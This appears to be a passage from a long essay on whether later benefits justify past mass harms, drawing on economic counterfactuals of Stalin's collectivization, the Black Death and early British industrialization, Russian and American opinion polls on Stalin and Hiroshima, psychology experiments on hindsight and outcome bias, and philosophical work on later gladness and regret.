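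The economists also changed their explanation of Tsarist backwardness. In 2013 they treated the peasant commune, which restricted its members' freedom to leave, as an important barrier to industry. On that view, collectivization at least removed an obstacle by destroying the communes. By 2014 they had found that communes mattered little and that the main barrier was consistent with monopoly power in industry, which a government can reduce without interfering in the villages.

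### Whether collectivization paid for anything

Defenders of collectivization argued that it would supply grain to export in exchange for machinery, and push peasants into the factories. Peasants did move, but farm productivity fell by about a fifth between 1928 and 1932. The state paid so little for grain that by 1932 the black-market price was 28 times the official one. Peasants slaughtered their animals, and the number of working horses fell from 27 million in 1928 to 16 million in 1933. Tractors replaced at most half of the lost pulling power, and building them took half the country's high-quality steel in 1932. As a result, some of the industry that peasants were supposed to finance was used to repair the damage to farming.

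Factories also wasted much of what they received. Between 1928 and 1940 capital outside agriculture grew 4.4 times and labour 3.7 times, but output grew only 2.75 times. The purges had removed skilled engineers, and managers had to use millions of untrained villagers.

The famine itself brought even less benefit. Farm output per head in 1931–33 was still above its level in the late nineteenth century, so Cheremukhin and colleagues conclude that the country had enough food to avoid any rise in mortality. The deaths came from how the government collected and distributed food. In their simulation of a Russia that removed only the distortions they associate with monopoly, manufacturing output was at least a third higher than the Soviet figures, and farm output was a quarter higher in the famine years.

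Economists who think better of Soviet planning agree about collectivization. Robert Allen, whose *Farm to Factory* (2003) credits the Soviet state with rescuing Russia from stagnation, also found that continuing the New Economic Policy without collectivization would probably have had better results. This is strong evidence against the claim that no milder course was available, but it does not settle whether such a course was politically possible. Tsars had tolerated the cartels for decades, and a simulation that abolishes them does not show that anyone in Russia was willing and able to do so.

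### Evidence in favour of the Soviet path

Synthetic control is a different method that doesn't require a model of the economy. It takes a weighted blend of other countries that developed like Russia before some event, and uses the blend's later path as the counterfactual. Korolev (2021) used it in *How Could Russia Have Developed without the Revolution of 1917?* and found that Russia would probably have escaped the collapse of the early 1920s and grown steadily for most of that decade. In most versions of the calculation, however, Russia without the revolution would have been less developed in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was. The result changes with the specification and becomes less certain the further it gets from 1917. The countries in the blend were also going through the Great Depression, which may make the Soviet record look better by comparison.

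Fernández Salguero reached a more favourable result for the years after 1928, using several methods. The main difficulty is that the New Economic Policy years were a recovery from civil war, so simply extending their growth rate would make the alternative look absurdly good. Fernández Salguero instead assumed that output would return to its pre-1914 trend:

log Y_t = log(trend)_t − G × ρ^(t − 1928)

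G is the gap in 1928, about 0.24 in logarithms, and ρ is the share of the gap that remains after each year, about 0.80. The trend grows by 1.4% a year. In this projection, the gap has nearly closed by 1940, and output per head has risen from an index of 100 in 1928 to about 146 (plausible range 126 to 171). The actual figure for the Russian core of the Soviet Union was about 204.

That large lead shrinks under harder tests. Fernández Salguero also compared Soviet growth with the 90th percentile of a set of plausible alternatives. In 1938 the Russian core was 4.2% above this line, while the Soviet Union as a whole was 7.6% below it. Another test applied the method as if the new policies had begun in 1921, and found an "effect" of 115% by 1928. Stalin's plans did not exist in those years, so the method had counted recovery as an effect of policy. The statistical blend also takes a third of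 its weight from Italy, then under Fascist rule, which makes it a poor model of liberal development.

These findings conflict less with the welfare estimates than they seem to, because Korolev and Fernández Salguero measure output, and a government can raise output by making people build steelworks while they eat less. In early work, Abram Bergson and Janet Chapman found that consumption per head did not regain its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Allen's estimates are more optimistic, but later historians have challenged his figures for the food available to households. The evidence supports the view that force made the Soviet economy grow unusually fast, but gives much less support to the view that Soviet citizens needed that force to become better off.

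### The Black Death and the price of labour

Sometimes a catastrophe clearly makes later people richer. The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Employers had to compete for the workers who were left. Parliament tried and failed to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a building labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague.

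The production function that Cheremukhin and colleagues use for Russian farms gives a rough idea of why output per worker can rise after many workers die. In it, output varies with labour raised to the power 0.6. If a third of the workers die while the land, animals and tools remain, total output falls by about 22%, but output per surviving worker rises by about 18%.

The economic historian John Munro showed that prices rose along with wages after the plague, so real wages did not improve much until the late 1370s. Many people who had lost their families in 1349 were dead by then. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue in *Unreal Wages?* (2019) that daily wages also exaggerate the improvement, because medieval labourers worked fewer days a year than historians had assumed. Skeletons from London cemeteries provide some independent evidence that lives improved. Sharon DeWitte found that people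 survived to older ages after the plague than before it, although this may partly be because the plague had killed the frailest.

None of this justifies the deaths. Wages rose partly because fewer people shared the land, and an average over the living leaves out what the dead lost. An heir may be much better off after a relative dies, but nobody thinks the inheritance is a reason to kill the relative. If higher average wages were enough to justify the deaths, they would also justify killing a third of the workers in any crowded farming country.

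Clearing new land, marrying later or farming better can raise output per worker without mass death. So even if later gains could outweigh the plague's deaths, as someone who adds up welfare across centuries might argue, that would not show the deaths were needed. Mass death did not reliably raise wages either. Stuart Borsch compared England with Egypt and found that the plague left Egypt with too few workers to maintain its irrigation works, and that Egyptian workers' living standards fell.

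Nobody chose the Black Death, so the question of whether it was justified hardly arises, but it becomes relevant when an official counts a similar gain in favour of a policy, as Trevelyan did with Ireland's emptied farms.

### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is a harder case than the plague because the growth was deliberate and the harm was spread over decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as it was ending. A spinner who started work in 1800 and died in 1840 would have had good reason to agree with Engels, even if the spinner's grandchildren had good reason to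 disagree.

Historians disagree about how bad the pause was, because estimates of real wages depend on which workers and prices they include. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) used new figures for earnings and the cost of living, and allowed for unemployment and family size. It found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's series for building workers shows a larger rise, but Allen replied that much of the difference came from Clark's price index. Even the optimistic series leave out some of what workers lost in the new industrial towns, such as clean air and years of life.

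Allen's explanation nearly implies that the pause was needed. In his model, new technology raised the demand for capital and so raised profits, which the owners reinvested in the factories that eventually raised wages. Paying that money out as wages earlier would have reduced investment. But the model assumes that savings come from property owners. Williamson pointed out that heavy government borrowing for the wars with France also drained investment, which suggests that peace might have allowed faster growth without lower wages.

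Some people at the time also claimed that the harm was necessary. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a shorter day would ruin them. Ten years later Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day, and the industry kept growing. Early industrial growth may have required low wages, but it apparently did not require such long hours. Judging "the industrial revolution" as a whole hides this difference.

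### Values, missing data and rival histories

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect records. The Soviet welfare estimates discount the future by about 4% a year, so consumption fifty years later counts for roughly an eighth as much as consumption now. Applied to a whole country over several generations, that rate counts people for less because they were born later, even if it may fairly describe one person's impatience. A lower rate would favour Stalin, since the projected gains go on indefinitely. No one can work out from production statistics which rate is right, or whether a gain to one person can make up for the death of another.

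Missing data are another problem. There are no reliable figures for Russian capital between 1913 and 1928, which are needed to judge how well the New Economic Policy worked. Cheremukhin and colleagues filled the gap by assumption and found that manufacturing productivity grew by 10% a year. That rate could not have lasted, so they had to choose a slower one for the years after 1928. If productivity grows by 0.5% a year, the consumer born in 1928 does almost equally well under the New Economic Policy and Stalin's policies. If it grows by 2%, Japan's rate between the wars, Stalin's policies leave that consumer worse off by 20% of consumption.

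The result depends most on which alternative history is used for comparison, and the data can't settle that choice. The Tsarist projection assumes that every economic distortion of 1913 would have lasted for decades, with no reform by any later government. It also leaves out the Second World War, so it can't settle the popular argument that Stalin's factories saved the country from Germany. The economists find that a Tsarist economy would have produced about as much by 1940, but they did not estimate how many tanks it would have built. Stalin's record looks worst when compared with Japan's path. But Japan in the 1930s was a militarized empire that invaded China, and the calculation leaves out the people it killed there, as well as those who died in the Soviet famine.

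## Surveys and experiments on how people judge past harm

Economists can compare Stalin's record with several alternative histories, but few people with an opinion about Stalin have tried to. *Dynamic of Stalin's Perception* (2019), from the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent polling organization, gives eleven years of Russians' answers to the question of whether the "lofty goals" of the Stalin era, and the results "achieved in a short time", justify what the Soviet people suffered.

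| Survey | Definitely yes | Yes, to some extent | No, in no way | Hard to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 3% | 24% | 60% | 13% |
| February 2010 | 5% | 29% | 58% | 9% |
| April 2011 | 4% | 26% | 61% | 10% |
| November 2012 | 4% | 21% | 60% | 15% |
| March 2015 | 7% | 38% | 42% | 13% |
| April 2017 | 7% | 29% | 49% | 14% |
| March 2019 | 13% | 33% | 45% | 9% |

The combined share answering yes rose from 27% to 46%, with one big jump between November 2012 and March 2015. It then fell nine points in 2017 and regained ten by 2019. These swings are too large to be sampling error in surveys of about 1,600 people. The pollsters changed "cost" to "human cost" in 2017, which may explain part of that year's fall, although 46% still answered yes to the new wording in 2019.

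The question is worded as if the goals were lofty and the results came quickly. Vladimir Gelman, a political scientist, called it a showcase of built-in bias, Trudolyubov reported on a blog of the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington. In 2014 another Russian pollster, the Public Opinion Foundation, asked whether the mass political repressions of Soviet times could be justified. Of those polled, 17% said they could and 53% said they could not.

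The Levada Center's own surveys show a similar gap. In April 2017, when 36% said the results justified the human toll, only 25% called the repressions themselves a political necessity, according to the Kyiv Post's *Poll shows number of Russians unaware of Stalin's repressions doubles* (2017). That was up slightly from 22% in 2012. Over the same five years, the share who called the repressions a political crime changed much more, falling from 51% to 39%, and the share who knew nothing about them rose from 6% to 13%.

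Russians' admiration for Stalin grew for years and then levelled off. The Levada Center's *Отношение к фигуре Сталина в июле 2026 года* ("Attitudes to Stalin in July 2026", 2026) reports that 56% of Russians agreed he was a great leader, twice the share in March 2016, while 11% disagreed. The share who agreed had not changed significantly in five years, and the share with a positive attitude to him had slipped from a peak of 63% in 2023 to 59%.

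### American opinion on Hiroshima

American opinion on the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed between roughly 100,000 and more than 200,000 people, has moved in the other direction. Gallup (2005) reports the longest series of polls. In August 1945, 85% of respondents approved of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities. In polls from 1990 onward, which asked people to look back on the bombing, approval stayed between 53% and 59%.

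Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports a much lower figure. In June 2025, 35% of 5,044 adults said the bombing was justified, 31% said it was not, and 33% were not sure. Ten years earlier, 56% had called it justified. But the 2025 survey offered "not sure" as an answer, and most people take such surveys online. The 2015 survey was conducted by telephone without that option. Rasmussen Reports' *58% Say Bombing Hiroshima, Nagasaki Was Good Decision* (2012) is a partial check, because that poll also left many people undecided.

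| Poll | In favour | Against | Undecided or no answer | In favour, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1945 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 89% |
| Gallup, 1990 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 56% |
| Gallup, 2005 | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2012 | 58% | 19% | 23% | 75% |
| Pew Research Center, 2015 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 62% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 35% | 31% | 33% | 53% |

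Support fell by twenty-one points between 2015 and 2025, but by only nine among people who took a side. The second figure is a fair comparison only if the undecided would have split like everyone else. In the 2012 poll, 23% were undecided and support was still 58%, which suggests that the new answer option does not explain the whole fall. However, the 2012 question was whether the bombing was a "good decision", and people may be more willing to call a decision good than justified.

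Even the first figure is hard to interpret, because Gallup has given two dates for the original poll. The table Gallup published in 2005 dates it to 10–15 August 1945, when most Americans did not yet know that the war was over. A later article by Gallup puts it about two weeks after the bombings, shortly after Japan's emperor announced the surrender. If the article is right, the 85% already knew that Japan had surrendered when they judged the bombings.

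In September 1945 the National Opinion Research Center asked Americans how they would have used the atomic bomb against Japan, if at all. Pew Research Center (2015) reports that 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities in general, 26% would have dropped the bomb where nobody lived, and 4% would not have used it. About 30% would therefore not have bombed a city, although only 10% had told Gallup that they disapproved of the bombing. Many people seem to have approved of a decision they would not have made, though these were different polls taken weeks apart.

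In the 2005 poll, 80% of Americans believed that the atomic bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57% approved of using them. At least 23% therefore believed the bombs had saved American lives and still did not approve. Americans were more divided about Japanese lives, with 41% believing the bombs had saved more than they took and 47% believing the opposite.

*What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns against reading the long decline in support for the bombings as a moral awakening. When CISAC's researchers asked about other strategies for ending the war, most Americans still supported the attacks but wished the government had explored alternatives. They seemed to want whatever would win the war and save American lives. These people had come to think a milder course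 might have worked, but they may have weighed Japanese deaths much as Americans did in 1945.

### Why approval rises or falls

New generations replace old ones too slowly to explain the sudden Russian jump. Between late 2012 and early 2015, only a few percent of adults can have died or come of age, but approval rose by twenty points. According to a 2019 BBC report, favourable opinions of Stalin also rose in every age group after 2015. Generational change matters more over longer periods. Support for a monument to Stalin grew fivefold among Russians aged 18 to 24 between 2005 and 2021, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians' Support for Stalin Monument Doubles in a Decade* (2021). In the United States, 48% of people aged 65 and over called the atomic bombing justified in 2025, compared with 27% of those under 30. Yet American approval of the bombing had already dropped to 53% by 1990, when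 many people who were adults in 1945 were still alive.

New evidence doesn't explain the Russian trend well either. The most damaging revelations came in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship, and admiration for Stalin grew after them. The Levada Center's *The Perception of Stalin* (2018) reports that the share of Russians who held Stalin guilty of killing millions fell from 62% to 44% in two years, though no archival evidence had cleared him in that time. The share who gave no answer rose from 16% to 29%, so much of the change may have been growing doubt or reluctance to speak. Ignorance also played a part. The Moscow Times (2018) reported a survey by the state pollster VTsIOM in which 47% of Russians aged 18 to 24 said they were hearing of the repressions for the first time.

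Propaganda and national politics fit the pattern better. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Stalin Puzzle* (2013) found that Stalin's rehabilitation in Russia coincided with Vladimir Putin's presidency. The political scientist Yekaterina Schulmann told the BBC's Russian service that Stalin was being promoted to Russians as the victor in the war and a wise leader. In July 2026, 21% of Russians who got news from YouTube channels denied that he was a great leader, compared with 11% of the whole sample. But people choose their news, so Stalin's critics may already have been more likely to watch those channels.

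In 2012 about the same share of Ukrainians and Russians viewed Stalin positively, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Gap between Ukrainians and Russians in their attitude to Stalin* (2023). By 2023 only 4% of Ukrainians did. LB.ua's *7% українців вважають Сталіна "великим вождем"* (2026) reports that the share of Ukrainians who called Stalin a great leader fell from 39% in 2002 to 7% in June 2026. Ukrainian opinion moved in the opposite direction from Russian opinion, though the same amount of time had passed in both countries and people in both could read the same archives. Ukraine also had a war with Russia and a government that condemned Stalin. Part of the contrast comes from who answers the surveys, because Ukrainian pollsters can no longer reach Crimea and the occupied east, and many people have fled.

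Some Russians may also hide what they think. Levada's interviewers visit people at home, and the Russian state has labelled the organization a foreign agent. *Russians have mixed feelings about Stalin, but only 2% condemn him* (Aris, 2025) describes a social media analysis which found that public criticism of Stalin had declined since the invasion of Ukraine. The analysis counted posts, so it doesn't show how many critics changed their minds and how many stopped speaking out.

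Changed values are the hardest cause to isolate, because a yes or no answer combines beliefs about what happened with a view of what matters. The gap between American men and women is a hint that values count, since both groups are judging the same events. In 2005, 73% of men and 42% of women approved of the atomic bombing. In 2025, 51% of men and 20% of women called it justified. The gap was 31 points both times, although the questions differed and overall support had fallen. Different beliefs about the war may also contribute to the gap, because in 2005 men were more likely than women to think that the bombs had saved lives.

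Surveys about past harm cannot include the people who would probably object to it most. The Levada Center (2017) asked 1,602 Russians whether any of their relatives had been victims of Stalin's repressions. Among the 337 who said yes, 54% described the period as one of mass terror, compared with 39% of those who said no, and 63% wanted the state to recognize the repressions as a crime, compared with 50%. Families that Stalin's government wiped out left no descendants to survey. The difference between the harmed group and others is even larger for Hiroshima. When Pew Research Center surveyed the United States and Japan in 2015, only 14% of Japanese respondents called the bombing justified.

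### What people think they would have known

Psychologists can isolate the effect of knowing an outcome by giving people the same story with different endings. Surveys are less suited to this because other things have also changed since the event. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) used an obscure war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants read a short account of the campaign and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group was given no ending, and each of the other four was told that a different outcome had occurred.

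People judged each outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. Readers who were not told the outcome gave the British about a 34% chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. The supposed outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant. As a result, even someone with no motive to rationalize can sincerely list reasons why events had to happen as they did.

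In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a third, participants made the same mistake about what other people would have known. Participants were largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them, so a warning to ignore it would probably not have been enough.

Replications of this experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, also lists failures from 2024 and 2025, both in studies that added measures of depression. The experiment is less dependable than textbooks suggest, but the bias itself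 is probably real, given the wider literature. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, including work on medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations.

People who overestimate how predictable the Soviet famine was might excuse Stalin, but they might just as well blame him more. Hindsight bias supports only one claim in a rationalization, that no milder policy was available, because the alternatives to forced collectivization seem unrealistic once it seems inevitable.

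### The same decision with a different result

Outcome bias affects the verdict more directly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

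The students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful case higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed case higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller. In one pair, where a physician had ordered a worthless test, the outcome made no difference to the average rating.

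Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result is some evidence of carelessness when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They ruled out this reason for relying on the outcome by giving the students all the relevant odds. People judging historical decisions rarely have such complete information. An American who learns that Japan surrendered days after the bombing of Hiroshima may reasonably infer that President Truman had grounds for expecting it, although the surrender is weak evidence of what was in his briefings.

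Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The rating fell more when a physician had made the decision (from 1.81 to 0.45) than when the patient had (from 1.76 to 0.90).

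The larger study also makes it less clear that people regard judging by outcomes as a mistake. In the original research, the people Baron and Hershey asked thought outcomes should not count. In the replication, the average participant thought they should, with scores above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). Their ratings were clearly biased. Most of the others seem to have openly accepted judging by results as a rule, though it was a poor rule here because they already knew the risk.

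Neither experiment had a version that left out the result, so we can't tell whether success raised people's opinion of the decision, failure lowered it, or both. This matters for catastrophes because, if the effect came mostly from failure, the experiments are better evidence of why people blame unlucky doctors than of why they excuse successful tyrants.

### Liking what is certain

People can be motivated to approve of an outcome even when they had no part in the decision. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people who supported neither party. They varied the apparent chances of the two candidates, George W. Bush and Al Gore. As a candidate's apparent chances rose, both his supporters and his opponent's supporters found his presidency more desirable. People who supported neither party did not. Kay and colleagues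 concluded that people rationalize a likely outcome when they care about it.

In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower urban speed limits. Those who thought it would definitely take effect judged it more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who thought it was almost certain but might still fail judged it less favourably than the comparison group, as if they were resisting it. This fits Duranty in Moscow and Trevelyan in Ireland only loosely, because both men approved while the outcome was still open. It fits later generations better, because they are judging a famine that ended ninety years ago and can no longer be resisted.

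Laurin tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) by comparing opinions in the days just before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force. The same happened with a smoking ban in Ontario and with Donald Trump's presidency in the United States. A few days leave little time to discover a ban's real advantages, so learning is an unlikely explanation. But because the period was so short, the studies do not show that the extra approval lasted, or that it would survive serious harm to the people concerned.

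Together with Fischhoff's work, these studies suggest that knowing an event happened may make people more likely to approve of it. Knowing what happened makes it seem more inevitable, and people find an event more acceptable when it seems inevitable. The experiments tested these two steps separately, with different materials, so the full sequence remains a hypothesis.

### Liking what one has chosen

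Leaders and their supporters have a further reason to approve of a past decision, because they made or backed it. In Jack Brehm's classic 1956 experiment, women rated household products such as a toaster, chose one of two to take home, and then rated everything again. They usually rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who has given up a good toaster can reduce that discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

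Half a century later M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what a person liked all along. Researchers measure the effect as a spread:

S = (C₂ − C₁) − (R₂ − R₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the ratings of the chosen item before and after the choice, and R₁ and R₂ are those of the rejected item. Suppose someone's true liking is 5.5 for a toaster and 4.5 for a lamp, but they carelessly rate both 5 at first. They will probably choose the toaster. If their second ratings are accurate, the spread is S = (5.5 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = 1, even though the choice didn't change how much they like either item.

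Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice before choosing, so the choice can't cause any spread between its two ratings. They found such a spread, which meant that decades of experiments had overstated the effect of choosing or perhaps mistaken noise for it. Researchers then had to show that the spread was larger in people who chose after the first rating and before the second than in the control group.

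Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman pooled 43 studies designed to avoid mistaking a hidden preference revealed by a choice for a change caused by it. They reported in 2021 that choosing still changed preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The holiday experiment that Cushman describes also avoids this problem, because a fake choice can't reveal a hidden preference. Tali Sharot, who led that research, found no change in preferences when a computer openly made the selection. She and her colleagues later found that the effect of choosing could last for two and a half to three years. Researchers have since extended related work on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, to people who rate AI outputs.

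The effect is better established than its explanation. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated another dissonance experiment, with nearly 4,900 participants. Students wrote essays in favour of a policy they disliked. Dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will come to like the policy more than those who had no choice, but the study found no reliable difference. Writing the essay did make students more favourable to the policy than writing about something neutral. People do come to like what they have chosen or argued for, but perhaps not because they need to feel consistent.

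### From the laboratory to a catastrophe

None of these experiments involved mass death. Their stakes were small or hypothetical, such as a fictional heart patient, a toaster received as a gift, or a speed limit. Stronger motives might make rationalization stronger in a real disaster, but grief and anger could also prevent it, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

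Judgments are often harsher when a bad outcome is real. In 2009 a group of scientists and an official assessed the earthquake risk in the Italian city of L'Aquila, six days before an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in jail for manslaughter. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) treats the verdict as a case of hindsight bias, because the court held that the defendants should have known more than anyone could. That reading is disputable, because prosecutors also accused them of giving false reassurance. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

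Outcome bias alone should therefore turn people against whoever presided over a catastrophe. It helps the leader only if somebody presents the result as a success. Stalin's defenders point to factories and to victory over Germany, and Truman's to the end of the war. This matters a great deal in the Russian polls, where a question that mentions great results gets far more approval than one about repressions. The questions also name different harms, so the comparison is rougher than an experiment, but it resembles telling one group that the patient recovered and another that he died.

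A harm is easier to present as a success when people want to believe it was one. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mackie and Ahn in which good outcomes improved people's view of their own group but bad ones did not damage it. If this holds for nations, citizens can credit their country with its achievements without blaming it for the deaths. Such a motive could explain why American and Japanese opinions on Hiroshima differ even though people in both countries know how the war ended. The difference could also arise because Japanese people know more about what the bombs did.

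People can disapprove of a harmful act even when they believe it had a good result and have a patriotic motive to defend it. American support for the atomic bombings of Japan has fallen since 1945, although most Americans have continued to believe that the bombs saved American lives.

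## Philosophical arguments about approval given afterwards

People who approve of a past harm are often wrong about something, such as how predictable the outcome was or how many people died. But someone might instead look back on an act with accurate information, sincere feelings and reasonable values, and be glad that it happened. Philosophers have asked whether this gladness shows that the act was right.

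The philosophers who have studied this inference most closely reject it as a general rule, but they disagree about where it fails and how much weight to give later approval. Most of their examples are private decisions, such as whether to have a child, and don't involve the propaganda and missing records that complicate judgments of famines and wars.

### Glad to have done it

Elizabeth Harman (2009) began *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. People often reason this way, for instance when they turn down a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks in order to see their families. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which doesn't require feeling happy.

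The same reasoning gives troubling results in other cases. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can predict that she will love her child and never wish the child away, so it seems that she should conceive now. The parents of a deaf baby must decide whether to give their son a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve to let a deaf person perceive speech. If they refuse, he will probably grow up to be a happy man whose friendships and character owe a lot to his deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they refused. Harman thinks the girl should wait and the parents should choose the implant, though she acknowledges that the second judgment is controversial.

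Approval given afterwards is sometimes easy to dismiss. If a drug warped someone's perceptions so badly that they were glad to have taken it while it ruined their life, nobody would count their gladness as a reason to take it. But the young mother isn't deluded. She may admit that waiting to have a child would have been better overall and still reasonably prefer that her child exists.

Harman traces the troubling conclusions to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference in the future, and will be at least as well placed then as now to know the facts and judge what is valuable, that person should have the same preference now.

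A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If I know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence, I will reasonably think a bridge unsafe, I should think it unsafe today. Beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about the bridge tonight will be the same tomorrow, so I can treat my future self as an expert. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed standard. Love can make a preference reasonable, and who we love changes over time. At fourteen, the mother doesn't yet have the particular child she will love at thirty, so she doesn't yet have the reason for her later preference.

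Harman applies the same point to suffering. Someone whose character was changed by a terrible experience may reasonably prefer that it happened, although it would have been unreasonable to want it beforehand. A flood survivor could therefore be sincerely glad of the life that followed without giving anyone a reason to want another flood.

### Glad either way

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties, love that child too, and be glad she waited. The reasoning therefore implies both that she should conceive now and that she should wait. At least one of these conclusions must be false.

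Harman argues that the fourteen-year-old can choose wrongly even though she will be happy with either choice, because having a child at that age would make her life go much worse, as an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see. Comparing how glad she would be about each choice doesn't settle the question either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be intensely glad to have had the child and would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent if she had not. Disasters have a similar asymmetry, since people can love the country that grew out of a war, but few feel much about a war that somebody prevented.

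Harman does not conclude that later gladness is worthless as evidence. She thinks it is usually a good sign, because the fact that makes a choice right is often the same fact that makes us glad of it. Working on the paper was better than seeing the film, and that is why she would be glad. She does not use probabilities, but a ratio makes the point clearer:

P(glad later | the choice was right) / P(glad later | the choice was wrong)

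Suppose, to use invented numbers, that when working for an evening is the right choice, a person is glad afterwards 90% of the time, and when it is the wrong choice, she is glad 30% of the time. Her gladness is three times as likely if working is right, so someone who began with even odds should become 75% confident that it is. But a mother will almost certainly be glad of her child whether or not she was right to conceive at fourteen. Her gladness is about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

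According to Harman, later gladness does not count as evidence if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading information, comes from love for someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two conditions matter most for catastrophes because they can affect even a reasonable and well-informed judge.

She can say that the parents' later preference misleads them only if she has a standard of what is better that does not come from that preference. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, does not share her view that being deaf is worse than being hearing, and many deaf people reject it. This is less of a problem with mass starvation, which people condemned both before and after it happened.

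### Gauguin and the missing regret

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave later success a bigger role. In his essay "Moral Luck" he imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who abandons his wife and children to paint in Tahiti, without knowing whether he will ever paint anything great. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* quotes Williams as saying that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". Williams was asking whether the choice was rational for Gauguin, and he did not think good paintings would remove the family's grounds for complaint. Even so, if success were the only thing that could justify any decision, judging decisions by their results would no longer be a bias.

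Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, summarizes a book in which he tried to find the flaw in this argument. He reads Williams as reasoning from Gauguin's feelings. The successful Gauguin has built his life around his art, which he could not have done without leaving his family, so he can't wish, all things considered, that he had stayed. On this reading, Williams infers that Gauguin was right to leave.

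Wallace accepts everything except the last step. The young mother can't wish she had waited either, but she still should have. Being unable to regret an act therefore does not justify it. Whether Gauguin had good enough reasons to leave depends on his situation when he left, while his inability to regret leaving depends on what he has come to care about since.

Other philosophers dispute this reading of Williams. Carla Bagnoli thinks he meant that Gauguin need not regret his decision because his artistic projects justified it from the start. Wallace (2016) replies in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* that Gauguin's later success would then play no part in justifying it. But even if Wallace has misread Williams, the case of the young mother still shows that not regretting a decision doesn't mean it was right.

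It is also hard to see how a later event could make an earlier act right. In *Regret and Affirmation*, the philosopher Karen Jones considers two possibilities and finds both unattractive. A later success might change whether the earlier act was justified, which looks like causation running backward in time. Or the act might have been justified all along, although nobody could have known it. A reckless person could then turn out to have been justified and a careful one unjustified, and neither could have told at the time.

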